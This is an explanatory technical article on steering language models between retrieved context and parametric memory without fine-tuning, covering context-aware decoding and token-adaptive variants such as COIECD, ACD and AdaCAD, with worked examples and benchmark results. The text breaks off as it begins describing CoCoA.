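# Steering how much a language model relies on its context or its memory, without fine-tuning it

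## Context, memory and what it means to steer between them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draws its answers from two sources. One is the context, which is the text supplied with a question, such as a web page fetched by a search tool. The other is parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can recall without needing it in the context. It is named after the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Usually the two sources agree, or only one is relevant to the question. For cases where they disagree, researchers have developed methods that change how much the model relies on each source while it runs, without changing its weights.

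*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" A trained model answers Paris. If the false sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" is placed before the question, the model may answer Paris, Lyon, or something that names both cities. A steering method is meant to push the model towards either Paris, the answer from memory, or Lyon, the answer from the context. A number called the steering strength, usually written α, sets how strong the push is. In Lou and colleagues' method, positive values of α favour memory and negative values favour the context. Other methods use the opposite convention, so readers need to know which one a method uses to interpret the sign.

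### How a model arrives at a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In an invented example, the logits after the sentence about Lyon are 6 for Lyon, 5 for Paris and far lower for every other token. Lyon then gets a probability of about 73% and Paris about 27%. Adding 2 to the logit of Paris swaps these percentages, but adding 2 to every logit changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

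Some steering methods only do this kind of arithmetic, just before the model picks its next token. One family runs the model a second time without the passage and uses the difference between the two runs' outputs. Another runs two small, separately tuned proxy models and uses the difference between their outputs to shift those of the target model, which is the model the operator wants to control.

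Other methods reach inside. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means stacks of layers that pass along one vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*:

$$x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

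where $x_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$. The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ comes from the attention heads, of which each layer has several. A head copies information between positions. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to that point, turns the match scores into weights with another softmax, and mixes the "value" vectors of those positions in the same proportions. In the running example, a head at work on the end of the question can put most of its weight on the word "Lyon" and carry that word forward. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Much of the research on stored facts looks for them in the MLPs, though Li and colleagues found signs that attention heads matter for recall too. After the last layer, a final "unembedding" step converts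 the vector at the last position into logits.

Since each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can change the sum that later layers use by scaling up a head's output, setting it to zero or adding a fixed vector at one layer. Some researchers distinguish context heads, which promote the answer from the context, from memory heads, which promote the answer from memory. Researchers disagree about whether heads divide this neatly.

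### When the two sources disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, formalized the problem by defining a knowledge conflict as a case in which the context and parametric memory support different answers. They created such cases automatically by taking a passage that answers a question and replacing the answer with another name. In one example, the edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, during the First World War. When asked whom the US fought, their model, a version of Google's T5 trained to answer questions from passages, still answered Germany. Across their tests, a T5 trained on ordinary search questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, which in 2021 naturally suggested that models ignore their context.

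A conflict that changes one name or fact and leaves the rest of the text alone is a substitution conflict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models stuck to their memory in these conflicts because the editing was crude. In one of their examples, London replaces Washington D.C. as the US capital, but the sentence goes on to mention the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers Washington D.C. So they had ChatGPT write whole passages in support of a false answer. In one of these, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with an official government website, a royal palace and a thriving cultural scene as evidence. A conflict in which a whole passage supports the changed fact is a coherent conflict. Given two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, GPT-4 stayed with its memory in only 8.9% of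 the cases where it chose one of the two answers, and ChatGPT in 3.7%.

Li and colleagues wrote substitution and coherent conflicts for the same facts, which makes the two easier to compare. Their substitution prompt for France is "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing", followed by the same sentence with its last word missing. The coherent version adds several sentences about Beijing as the heart of France before the incomplete sentence. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, completed 78.1% of prompts with the true answer without conflicting context, 11.3% with a substitution conflict and 0.2% with a coherent conflict.

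Substitution rarely changed the answers of the models that Xie and colleagues tested, but it almost always changed Gemma's. The form of the prompt probably explains much of this difference. Swapping a name inside a longer passage leaves clues that point to the original. The prompts of Li and colleagues instead ask the model to finish a sentence it has just seen in full, which encourages copying. Gemma was also a base model, with no training as an assistant. "Substitution conflict" therefore covers tests of quite different difficulty, and a steering result on one may not carry over to another.

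Newer models still have this problem. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions that all five could answer from memory. Each question came with a document arguing for a wrong option. On most of the datasets, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time. The exception was FaithEval, whose false claims are blatant. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and those were much more likely to keep the right answer.

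### Why an operator may want either answer

In 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A model trained before that date will describe Chevron as good law, and a retrieved summary of the new ruling should override its memory. A model trained later should instead rely on its memory when the search tool returns an old textbook chapter. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, built a benchmark of 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. A single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of the answers that Llama had right without retrieval and 37% of Qwen's (both are families of open models). Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.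 In a stress test on GPT-5.5, a strong model, outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

How much a model should rely on its context can change within one conversation. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) imagine a reader who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument. The reply should stick to the article. If the reader then asks what critics would say, a reply based only on the article is useless, because the article may present doubtful claims as settled fact.

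These cases involve two goals. Faithfulness means using relevant context even when it contradicts parametric memory. Robustness to irrelevant context means giving the same answer as without the context when the context does not bear on the question. If the passage in the running example were about French cheese, the right answer would still be Paris. Models can fail badly at robustness. When Xie and colleagues added one unrelated passage to questions that Llama2-7B had answered consistently from memory, the model repeated its memory answer 6.3% of the time and took an answer from the passage 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT answered "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, which Xie and colleagues regarded as acceptable but which is also a failure of robustness as defined here.

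A dial between context and memory does not itself detect whether a passage is true, current or on topic, so a person or another system has to judge that. Sometimes the judgement can go straight into the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 of their test cases. Giving the dates alone changed little.

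Adjusting how much a model relies on its context also doesn't help it choose between retrieved passages that contradict each other, because the conflicting answers are all in the context. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that about 25% of unambiguous factual questions led to conflicting answers among Google's top ten results.

### How researchers measure reliance

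The usual measure is string matching. Each test item has a memory answer (Paris) and a context answer (Lyon), and the experimenter counts how often the output contains each one. Lou and colleagues search the first 256 tokens and sort every output into four classes: memory answer only, context answer only, both, or neither. On one standard test, Llama-3.1-8B without steering gave only the memory answer in 33.7% of outputs and only the context answer in 49.4%. The remaining 17% or so contained both or neither, so a method can raise one share without lowering the other by the same amount.

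Older work often folds the two shares into one number, the memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original (memory) answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted (context) answers. For the Llama figures above it comes to about 41%. The ratio leaves out every output that gives neither answer, so a method that wrecks half the outputs can still score well on it.

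A third measure, exact match, is the share of outputs that match a single reference answer. Li and colleagues use the true answer as the reference when they steer toward memory and the passage's answer when they steer toward context.

None of these measures shows whether the model was right to follow the chosen source. Memory can be wrong too. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying fame, GPT-4 answered 48.7% incorrectly when given no passage. Many experiments avoid this problem by keeping only the items that a model answers correctly from memory. That isolates the conflict between context and memory, but it also makes steering toward memory look more like steering toward truth than it would in use.

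Six datasets recur in the experiments.

- NQ-Swap applies the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages, and measures whether a model reads the altered name or recalls the old one.
- MemoTrap, from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), asks for a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar ending, for instance a quote that begins with "Absence" and ends in "heavy". It measures whether an instruction beats rote recall.
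- CounterFact, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), pairs a true answer with a false one in each of 21,919 records. Its makers wanted to test edits to a model's weights; conflict researchers put the false answer in the prompt instead.
- ParaConflict is the set by Li and colleagues, with plain, substitution and coherent prompts for facts such as capitals, athletes' sports and company headquarters.
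- MacNoise, by Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, contains passages that GPT-4 wrote to contradict the right answer, because its makers found simple name swaps unrealistic.
- DynamicQA, by Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, has 11,378 question-answer pairs on facts that stay put, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. It measures how readily context updates each kind.

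These datasets are convenient but not realistic. Human graders judged the swapped name a grammatical fit in 84% of the Natural Questions passages they checked, compared with 98% for the originals. DynamicQA comes closest to real disagreement, but its category of changing facts is unreliable. Marjanović and colleagues identified these facts by counting edits, and found that facts with competing versions in the training data are harder to update with context. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) argues that many of the facts labelled as changing never changed, and notes that changing facts were easier to update on a rival benchmark, MULAN.

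### What stays fixed and what a method needs

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training, works on this problem. Longpre and colleagues trained their T5 model on swapped passages, which reduced its answers from memory to a negligible level. But such training builds in a preference for one source, and the cases above call for different sources at different times.

"Without fine-tuning" means here that the target model's weights stay fixed, so the same copy can rely more on the context for one request and more on memory for the next. Steering may still require training other models or collecting examples. Proxy methods tune small models. A method that runs the model twice and reuses the outputs of chosen attention heads first needs examples to choose the heads, though Li and colleagues needed only four. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1 to follow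 or ignore context on command, then found a single direction in one layer of that copy that controls the choice. The same direction also worked in Llama versions without the extra training.

The simplest way to steer a model between context and memory is to tell it which to use. Li and colleagues instructed Gemma-2b to ignore the passage and answer from memory. True answers rose from 11.3% to 29.6% under substitution conflicts and from 0.2% to 10.5% under coherent ones, but most answers were still not true. Larger models follow instructions better, so other methods may have less to add there.

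The methods an operator can use beyond the prompt depend on their access to the model. Lou and colleagues note that their method needs the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, so it doesn't work on models that a company offers only through an interface. None of the methods in the table below work if the interface returns only text. Probabilities and logits are closer to each other than the table suggests, because the logarithms of a full set of probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the output of softmax. The practical limit is how much of the vocabulary the provider reveals, since no calculation can promote "Paris" if the list of returned tokens leaves it out.

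| Access to the target model | Methods | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Contrasting predictions with and without the context, at a fixed strength or one that varies by token | A second run without the context |
| Full logits | Adding the difference between two proxy models | Two small models that use the same tokens as the target |
| Internal activations | Switching off or rescaling attention heads, in one run or two; adding a direction or feature to the residual stream | Example questions for choosing the heads or fitting the direction |

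## Contrasting the model's predictions with and without the context

One way to make a model rely more on a passage is to run it with and without the passage and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls this context-aware decoding (CAD), where decoding is the step that turns logits into a chosen token. In the paper's opening example, LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, is given a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but it still answers "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won.

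### How CAD picks a token

For each token of the answer, CAD goes through four steps.

1. Run the model on the passage, the question and the answer so far. Call the resulting logits $z^{\text{ctx}}$.
2. Run the same model on the question and the answer so far, leaving out the passage. Call these logits $z^{\text{pri}}$, for "prior", meaning what the model expects from memory.
3. Combine the two sets of logits and apply softmax:

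$$p(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,z^{\text{ctx}}-\alpha\,z^{\text{pri}}\right]_y$$

4. Pick a token $y$ from these probabilities, add it to the answer in both runs, and start again.

The expression in brackets equals $z^{\text{ctx}}+\alpha(z^{\text{ctx}}-z^{\text{pri}})$, which is the ordinary logits plus α times the change the passage made to them. Here a positive α favours the context, the opposite of Lou and colleagues' convention. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

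Take the question about the capital of France again, with the false sentence about Lyon as the passage. The logits below are invented.

| | Paris | Lyon | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 4 | 2 | Paris |
| Without the passage | 5 | 0 | Paris |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | Paris |
| CAD, α = 1 | 3 | 4 | Lyon |

If tokens other than Paris and Lyon have negligible probability, the probability of Paris is 88% under ordinary decoding, 62% at α = 0.5 and 27% at α = 1. CAD makes Lyon the more likely answer at α = 1, even though the model favours Paris both with and without the passage, because the passage moves the logits towards Lyon and CAD amplifies that shift.

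### Where the formula comes from

Shi and colleagues derived CAD from pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly two events go together. For a passage $c$ and a next token $y$, given the question $x$ and the answer so far $y_{<t}$, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log\frac{p(y\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{p(y\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the invented example, the passage raises the probability of Lyon from 0.7% to 11.9%, almost 18 times, and lowers that of Paris from 99.3% to 88.1%. CAD multiplies each token's ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to the power α:

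$$\tilde p(y)\propto p_{\text{ctx}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{pri}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 1, Lyon scores 0.119 × 17.8 = 2.12 and Paris scores 0.881 × 0.887 = 0.78. Dividing each score by their sum gives Lyon a probability of 73%, as in the table. The logarithm of the score is $(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{ctx}}-\alpha\log p_{\text{pri}}$, which is the version with logits, but with log-probabilities in their place. Softmax gives the same result for both versions because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant.

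Earlier researchers had used the same idea, in the form of mutual information, to discourage chatbots from giving generic replies. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) had applied it to summaries, using the model's uncertainty at each step to decide when to use it. Image generators use the same contrast, called "classifier-free guidance", with a text description in place of the passage.

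Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the image version of this method to language models a month after CAD appeared. Their strength γ equals 1+α, and they contrasted the model's predictions given the whole prompt with its predictions given almost no prompt. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On TriviaQA, where the model had to recall the answers, its score fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also scored slightly lower. These results fit the formula, which helps when the answer depends on the text in the prompt but does little when the answer is in the weights.

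### How large α has to be

The α needed to change an answer depends on how much the passage changes the model's predictions. In the first example, Paris leads Lyon by 2 with the passage and by 5 without it, so under CAD its lead is 2 − 3α, and Lyon wins once α exceeds 2/3. Now suppose the passage has little effect, so that the logits for Paris and Lyon are still 4 and 2 with it but are 4.5 and 2 without it. Paris's lead is then 2 − 0.5α, and α must exceed 4 before Lyon wins.

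Turning α up that far can also make the model output nonsense, because CAD amplifies every difference between the runs, including accidental ones among tokens that make no sense as answers. Suppose the second example also has a nonsense token, with a logit of −6 with the passage and −9 without it. At α = 1 its score is −3, which is too low for the model to choose it. At α = 5 its score is 9, while Lyon has 2 and Paris 1.5, so the model outputs the nonsense token. It is therefore hard to use CAD to make a model follow a passage that it mostly ignores.

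### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. Only FLAN-T5 had been trained on instructions. For knowledge conflicts they set α to 1, always took the most probable token, and counted exact matches with the answer in the passage. In MemoTrap the instruction served as the passage. For example, they ran a model on "Write a quote that ends in the word 'early'" followed by "Better late than", and again on "Better late than" alone. The table gives the percentage correct for the larger model in each family, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

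| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

With CAD, LLaMA-30B got almost four times as many NQ-Swap questions right, which made CAD the standard baseline for later work. But it also gained ten points on the unaltered questions, whose passages contain the true answer. So some of the improvement probably came from getting a model that used passages poorly to use them at all, rather than from resolving conflicts between the passage and its memory. FLAN-T5, which already used passages well, gained only four points on NQ-Swap and lost three on the unaltered questions, which had been part of its training. Every test treated the passage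 or instruction as correct, so the results don't show what CAD does when the passage is wrong.

CAD also made summaries more faithful to the article. On CNN and Daily Mail news stories, CAD with α = 0.5 raised LLaMA-30B's score from 76.8 to 87.8 on FactKB, an automatic check of whether a summary agrees with its source. Xu (2023) repeated the experiment at α = 0.3 with eight models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*. FactKB scores improved for six of the models on the same news stories and for all eight on a second news collection.

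Results were less clear-cut for summaries written to answer a particular query. On one such dataset, drawn from debates, Xu found that raising α from 0 to 0.5 lifted the average FactKB score from 32.7 to 38.7 but slightly reduced the overlap with human-written summaries. Xu suggests this is because the human summaries reword their sources heavily, so a summary that stays close to the source resembles them less.

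### Newer models gain less

Models have since become much better at reading passages, and CAD's advantage has mostly disappeared. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested it on NQ-Swap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the passage's answer to 50.6% of questions without CAD and 49.4% with it. For Ministral-3-8B, CAD lowered the share from 49.8% to 44.4%.

CAD did much worse when the passage was a distraction. Tao and Agrawal wrote passages that mention something of the same type as the answer, such as a nearby year, but don't contain the answer. Llama got 60.4% of the questions right without a passage, 36.2% with a distracting passage, and 11.4% with a distracting passage and CAD.

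CAD's apparent gains on other tasks may largely reflect changes in wording. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, CAD raised Llama's exact-match score from 43.4% to 53.6% when the model had the supporting documents. On maths problems about tables, the score rose from 18.4% to 27.2%. But exact match rejects a correct answer with a few extra words. When Tao and Agrawal had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answers were right in substance, CAD lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 80.0% on HotpotQA and from 54.4% to 49.1% on the table problems. On NQ-Swap, accuracy by the same measure rose slightly, from 62.2% to 64.0%.

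Results for long answers are also mixed. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ambiguous questions along with facts from five retrieved passages. CAD raised the share of expected answers that the model included from 52.5% to 56.2%. On a second task, which was to name people born in a given place using a list of checked facts, accuracy went from 65.9% to 63.6% with CAD, a difference within the margin of error.

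In one of Tao and Agrawal's examples, CAD replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model gives that answer with or without the passage. CAD answers Richard Harris, the actor who died. Presumably a passage about the first Dumbledore actor made Harris somewhat more likely, and CAD amplified that change enough to put Harris ahead of Gambon. The same arithmetic produced Lyon in the first example, where the model also preferred Paris both with and without the context. The formula does not distinguish between an answer the passage supports and one that becomes more likely only because the passage is about something related.

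Shi and colleagues pointed out that a truly irrelevant passage would do no harm, because it would leave the probabilities unchanged and there would be no difference to amplify. But real passages nearly always change the probabilities a little.

### Why no fixed strength suits every case

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, explain these failures by placing CAD in a wider family of distributions:

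$$q_\tau(y)\propto p_{\text{ctx}}(y)^{\tau}\times p_{\text{pri}}(y)^{1-\tau}$$

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes ordinarily with the passage. Values in between blend the two runs. The PMI version of CAD multiplies out to $p_{\text{ctx}}^{1+\alpha}\,p_{\text{pri}}^{-\alpha}$, so CAD is the case τ = 1+α. Any positive α puts τ above its ordinary decoding value of 1, and the negative exponent penalises tokens for being likely from memory.

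Jiang and colleagues proved that the method solves a different problem in each range of α. Between 0 and 1, the result is the distribution closest to the model's memory among those within a set distance of its prediction with the passage. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Above 1, the result is the distribution that best combines closeness to the prediction with the passage and distance from memory. At α = 1, distance from memory counts half as much as closeness to the prediction with the passage.

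To see what this does to a choice between two answers, let $\ell^{\text{pri}}$ be the lead of Paris over Lyon in logits without the passage, and $\ell^{\text{ctx}}$ its lead with the passage. Then

$$\ell(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,\ell^{\text{pri}}+\tau\,\ell^{\text{ctx}}$$

This is a straight line in τ, so the preferred answer changes at most once, at

$$\tau^*=\frac{\ell^{\text{pri}}}{\ell^{\text{pri}}-\ell^{\text{ctx}}}$$

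For the two earlier examples this gives 5/3 and 5, matching the thresholds of α = 2/3 and α = 4.

Suppose a model that reads well prefers Paris by 5 logits from memory but Lyon by 3 with the passage. Its answer changes from Paris to Lyon at τ = 0.625. To get the right answer, τ has to be lower than that if the passage is a hoax, and higher if France has moved its capital since the model was trained. The logits could be the same in both situations, so any fixed τ gets one of them wrong. When the passage is false, raising τ above 1 makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, with the odds in favour of Lyon going from about 20 to 1 at τ = 1 to about 60,000 to 1 at τ = 2.

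Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on TriState-Bench, their set of questions grouped by whether a given model's memory, the passage or both are right. These are the percentages of exact matches for the base version of Llama-3-8B:

| τ | α | Only the passage is right | Only memory is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 |
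| 0.75 | −0.25 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |

Up to τ = 0.75, each step gains correct answers when the passage is right and loses them when memory is right. Beyond that, accuracy falls in every case. The other three base models tested, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama-2 families, did best at τ = 1 when only the passage was right, scoring between 86% and 91%. So on this benchmark a positive α didn't help any of the four models, even in the situation CAD was designed for. Under ordinary decoding, all four already answer Lyon when given a misleading passage about the capital of France. CAD is useful when a passage shifts a model's probabilities without changing its answer, which was common in 2023 and seems to be much rarer now.

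The last column of the table needs another explanation, because there the passage and memory support the same answer. The two runs also differ in when they stop writing, and CAD amplifies that difference too. Llama-3-8B kept going after the right answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it gave "Sudan" at τ = 0.75 but copied a full sentence from the passage at τ = 2. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website text, much like the nonsense token in the invented example. Some of CAD's losses in exact match therefore come from answers that draw on the right source but have the wrong length or form.

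Since the right τ differs from question to question, later methods adjust it token by token.

### The same contrast for personalisation

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses the CAD formula to control how far a model adapts its reply to a user. For example, the context might be the remark "I am a toddler" and the question a request to explain Newton's second law. The strength parameter, λ, corresponds to α and can also be negative. Values between −1 and 0, the blending range of the family above, weaken the remark's effect, and −1 removes it.

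To test the control, He and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat describe films to people who said they liked an unrelated genre. Fifteen participants each rated how personalised 70 descriptions were, in shuffled order, with λ ranging from −1 to 3. Ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67). At λ = −1, a request from a comedy fan about *Blade Runner 2049* produced a standard summary. At λ = 3, the model described humorous exchanges between the film's androids and comic relief in Jared Leto's performance. Participants didn't rate accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether a higher λ makes the descriptions misleading. On a separate set of science questions, accuracy dropped by at most 4.6% at λ = 3.

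*Context Steering* (ICLR 2025) reports two limits that also apply to CAD. λ values of 4 or more typically caused numerical problems, and a negative λ did not reliably produce the opposite of the context. For example, pushing away from "I am of low STEM proficiency" had a weaker effect than pushing towards "I am of high STEM proficiency".

### What the second run costs

People often say that CAD doubles the cost of running a model, but the passage goes through the model only once. If the passage has $|c|$ tokens, the question $|x|$ and the answer $|y|$, Xu puts the computation at roughly

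$$(|c|+2|x|+2|y|)\times 2N$$

operations for a model with $N$ parameters, compared with $(|c|+|x|+|y|)\times 2N$ for ordinary decoding. With a passage of 1,000 tokens and a question and answer of 20 tokens each, that is about 4% more arithmetic.

CAD nearly doubles the time spent writing the answer, because each new token needs two runs of the model. On a single consumer graphics card, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token for ordinary decoding and 0.077 for CAD. An operator can save time by processing both runs together as a batch, but that takes more memory. The delay is small for a short answer about a long document, but it affects almost all of the running time of a chatbot that writes long replies to short prompts. Classifier-free guidance has a similar overhead, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it is not widely used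 for running language models.

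## Adjusting the contrast token by token

CAD applies the same contrast to every token, whether or not the context and memory agree. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on 500 questions, replacing the answer in each passage with the one Llama-3-70B gave from memory so that context and memory agreed. CAD still cut accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0%. It also reshuffled the 20 most likely tokens about as much as it did on NQ-Swap, where every passage contains a substituted answer.

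Later methods keep CAD's two runs but set the contrast strength separately for each token. Most fit the power family, in which τ = 0 means memory alone, τ = 1 means ordinary decoding with the passage, and τ = 2 means CAD at α = 1. They differ in the signal they use to set τ.

Three invented cases help compare them. In each, Paris leads Lyon by 5 logits without the passage. With the passage, Paris still leads by 2 in the first case, Lyon leads by 3 in the second, and Lyon leads by 6 in the third. All other tokens have negligible probability.

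### Entropy bounds and entropy weights

Several methods use entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, started from the observation that text written by a language model stays within a narrow band of entropy. They reasoned that tokens outside the band point to a conflict. Their method, COIECD, computes for each candidate token

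$$-\log p_{\text{ctx}}(y)-H(p_{\text{pri}})$$

which is how surprising the token is with the passage, minus the entropy of the run without it. A softmax over these values and two cut-offs then separate tokens inside the band from tokens outside. At the recommended settings, tokens inside keep their ordinary score with the passage, and tokens outside get CAD's contrast at α = 1.

In the published formula, though, $H(p_{\text{pri}})$ is the same for every candidate, so the softmax cancels it. The band therefore depends only on the run with the passage. If one token is more than four times as likely as any other, that token keeps its ordinary score. If several tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, they all get the contrast. The least likely tokens in the vocabulary also get it, but this rarely matters. In all three invented cases, the leading answer is at least seven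 times as likely as its rival, so COIECD gives the same answer as ordinary decoding.

Yuan and colleagues split Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with the memory of Llama-2-13B. Without a conflict, ordinary decoding answered 73.1% of questions correctly, CAD 67.5% and COIECD 72.4%. With a conflict, the scores were 38.5%, 40.5% and 39.9%. COIECD avoided most of CAD's loss in accuracy and kept most of its gain, but CAD's gain was only 2 percentage points. When a search system supplied the passages for questions the model couldn't answer from memory, COIECD and ordinary decoding both scored 16.8%.

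Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, used entropy to guard against bad search results. Their method, ACD, sets

$$\tau=\frac{H(p_{\text{pri}})}{H(p_{\text{pri}})+H(p_{\text{ctx}})}$$

A passage that makes the model more certain gets more than half the weight, and one that makes it less certain gets less than half. Since τ never exceeds 1, ACD blends the two runs and never exaggerates the passage's effect. In the three cases, τ is 0.10, 0.17 and 0.70, and the answers are Paris, Paris and Lyon.

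Kim and colleagues gave each model the top search result for every question. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B got 61.7% right without a passage, 61.3% with one, 49.7% with CAD and 66.3% with ACD. On the TriviaQA questions with noisy passages, ACD raised accuracy from 36.0% to 43.8%. With good passages, it helped slightly on TriviaQA but lowered accuracy by about a point on Natural Questions.

They tested only base models. An assistant model may open with "According to the given context" when it has a passage and answer directly when it has none. The two distributions then differ because of style, which is a problem for every method in this family.

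### Divergence between the two runs

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{pri}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ctx}}\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. AdaCAD uses the JSD as CAD's α, so positive values favour the context and τ = 1 + JSD.

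The three cases give τ = 1.05, 1.83 and 1.96. AdaCAD therefore applies almost no contrast where Paris still leads by 2, although τ would have to exceed 1.67 to produce Lyon. It applies the most contrast where the model already answers Lyon. It can change the answer only when the passage has brought Paris and Lyon close together. If Paris led by just 0.5 with the passage, the divergence would be 0.20, and a contrast of 0.11 would be enough to produce Lyon.

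This fits the results on Llama-3-70B. On questions where memory and passage agreed, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, close to the 88.2% of ordinary decoding. On NQ-Swap, it gave the passage's answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for CAD. AdaCAD therefore avoids most of the harm CAD does when memory and passage agree, but achieves less than half of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap.

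In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, AdaCAD correctly answered how many steps the CN Tower has, while ordinary decoding and CAD did not. The passage gives one figure for the main deck and a higher one for the level above. Ordinary decoding picked the lower figure, and CAD described people who had climbed the stairs.

Varying the strength also worked better than tuning a fixed one. When Wang and colleagues tuned CAD's α separately for five datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for untuned AdaCAD. But AdaCAD's α is an imperfect signal of conflict. Its highest value within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and still reached 0.28 where there was no conflict. In summaries and other long outputs, models tend to open with generic words on which the two runs agree, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, which brings back a fixed contrast at a lower strength.

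### Combining several confidence signals

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argued that one measure of divergence misses subtle conflicts, and combined three signals:

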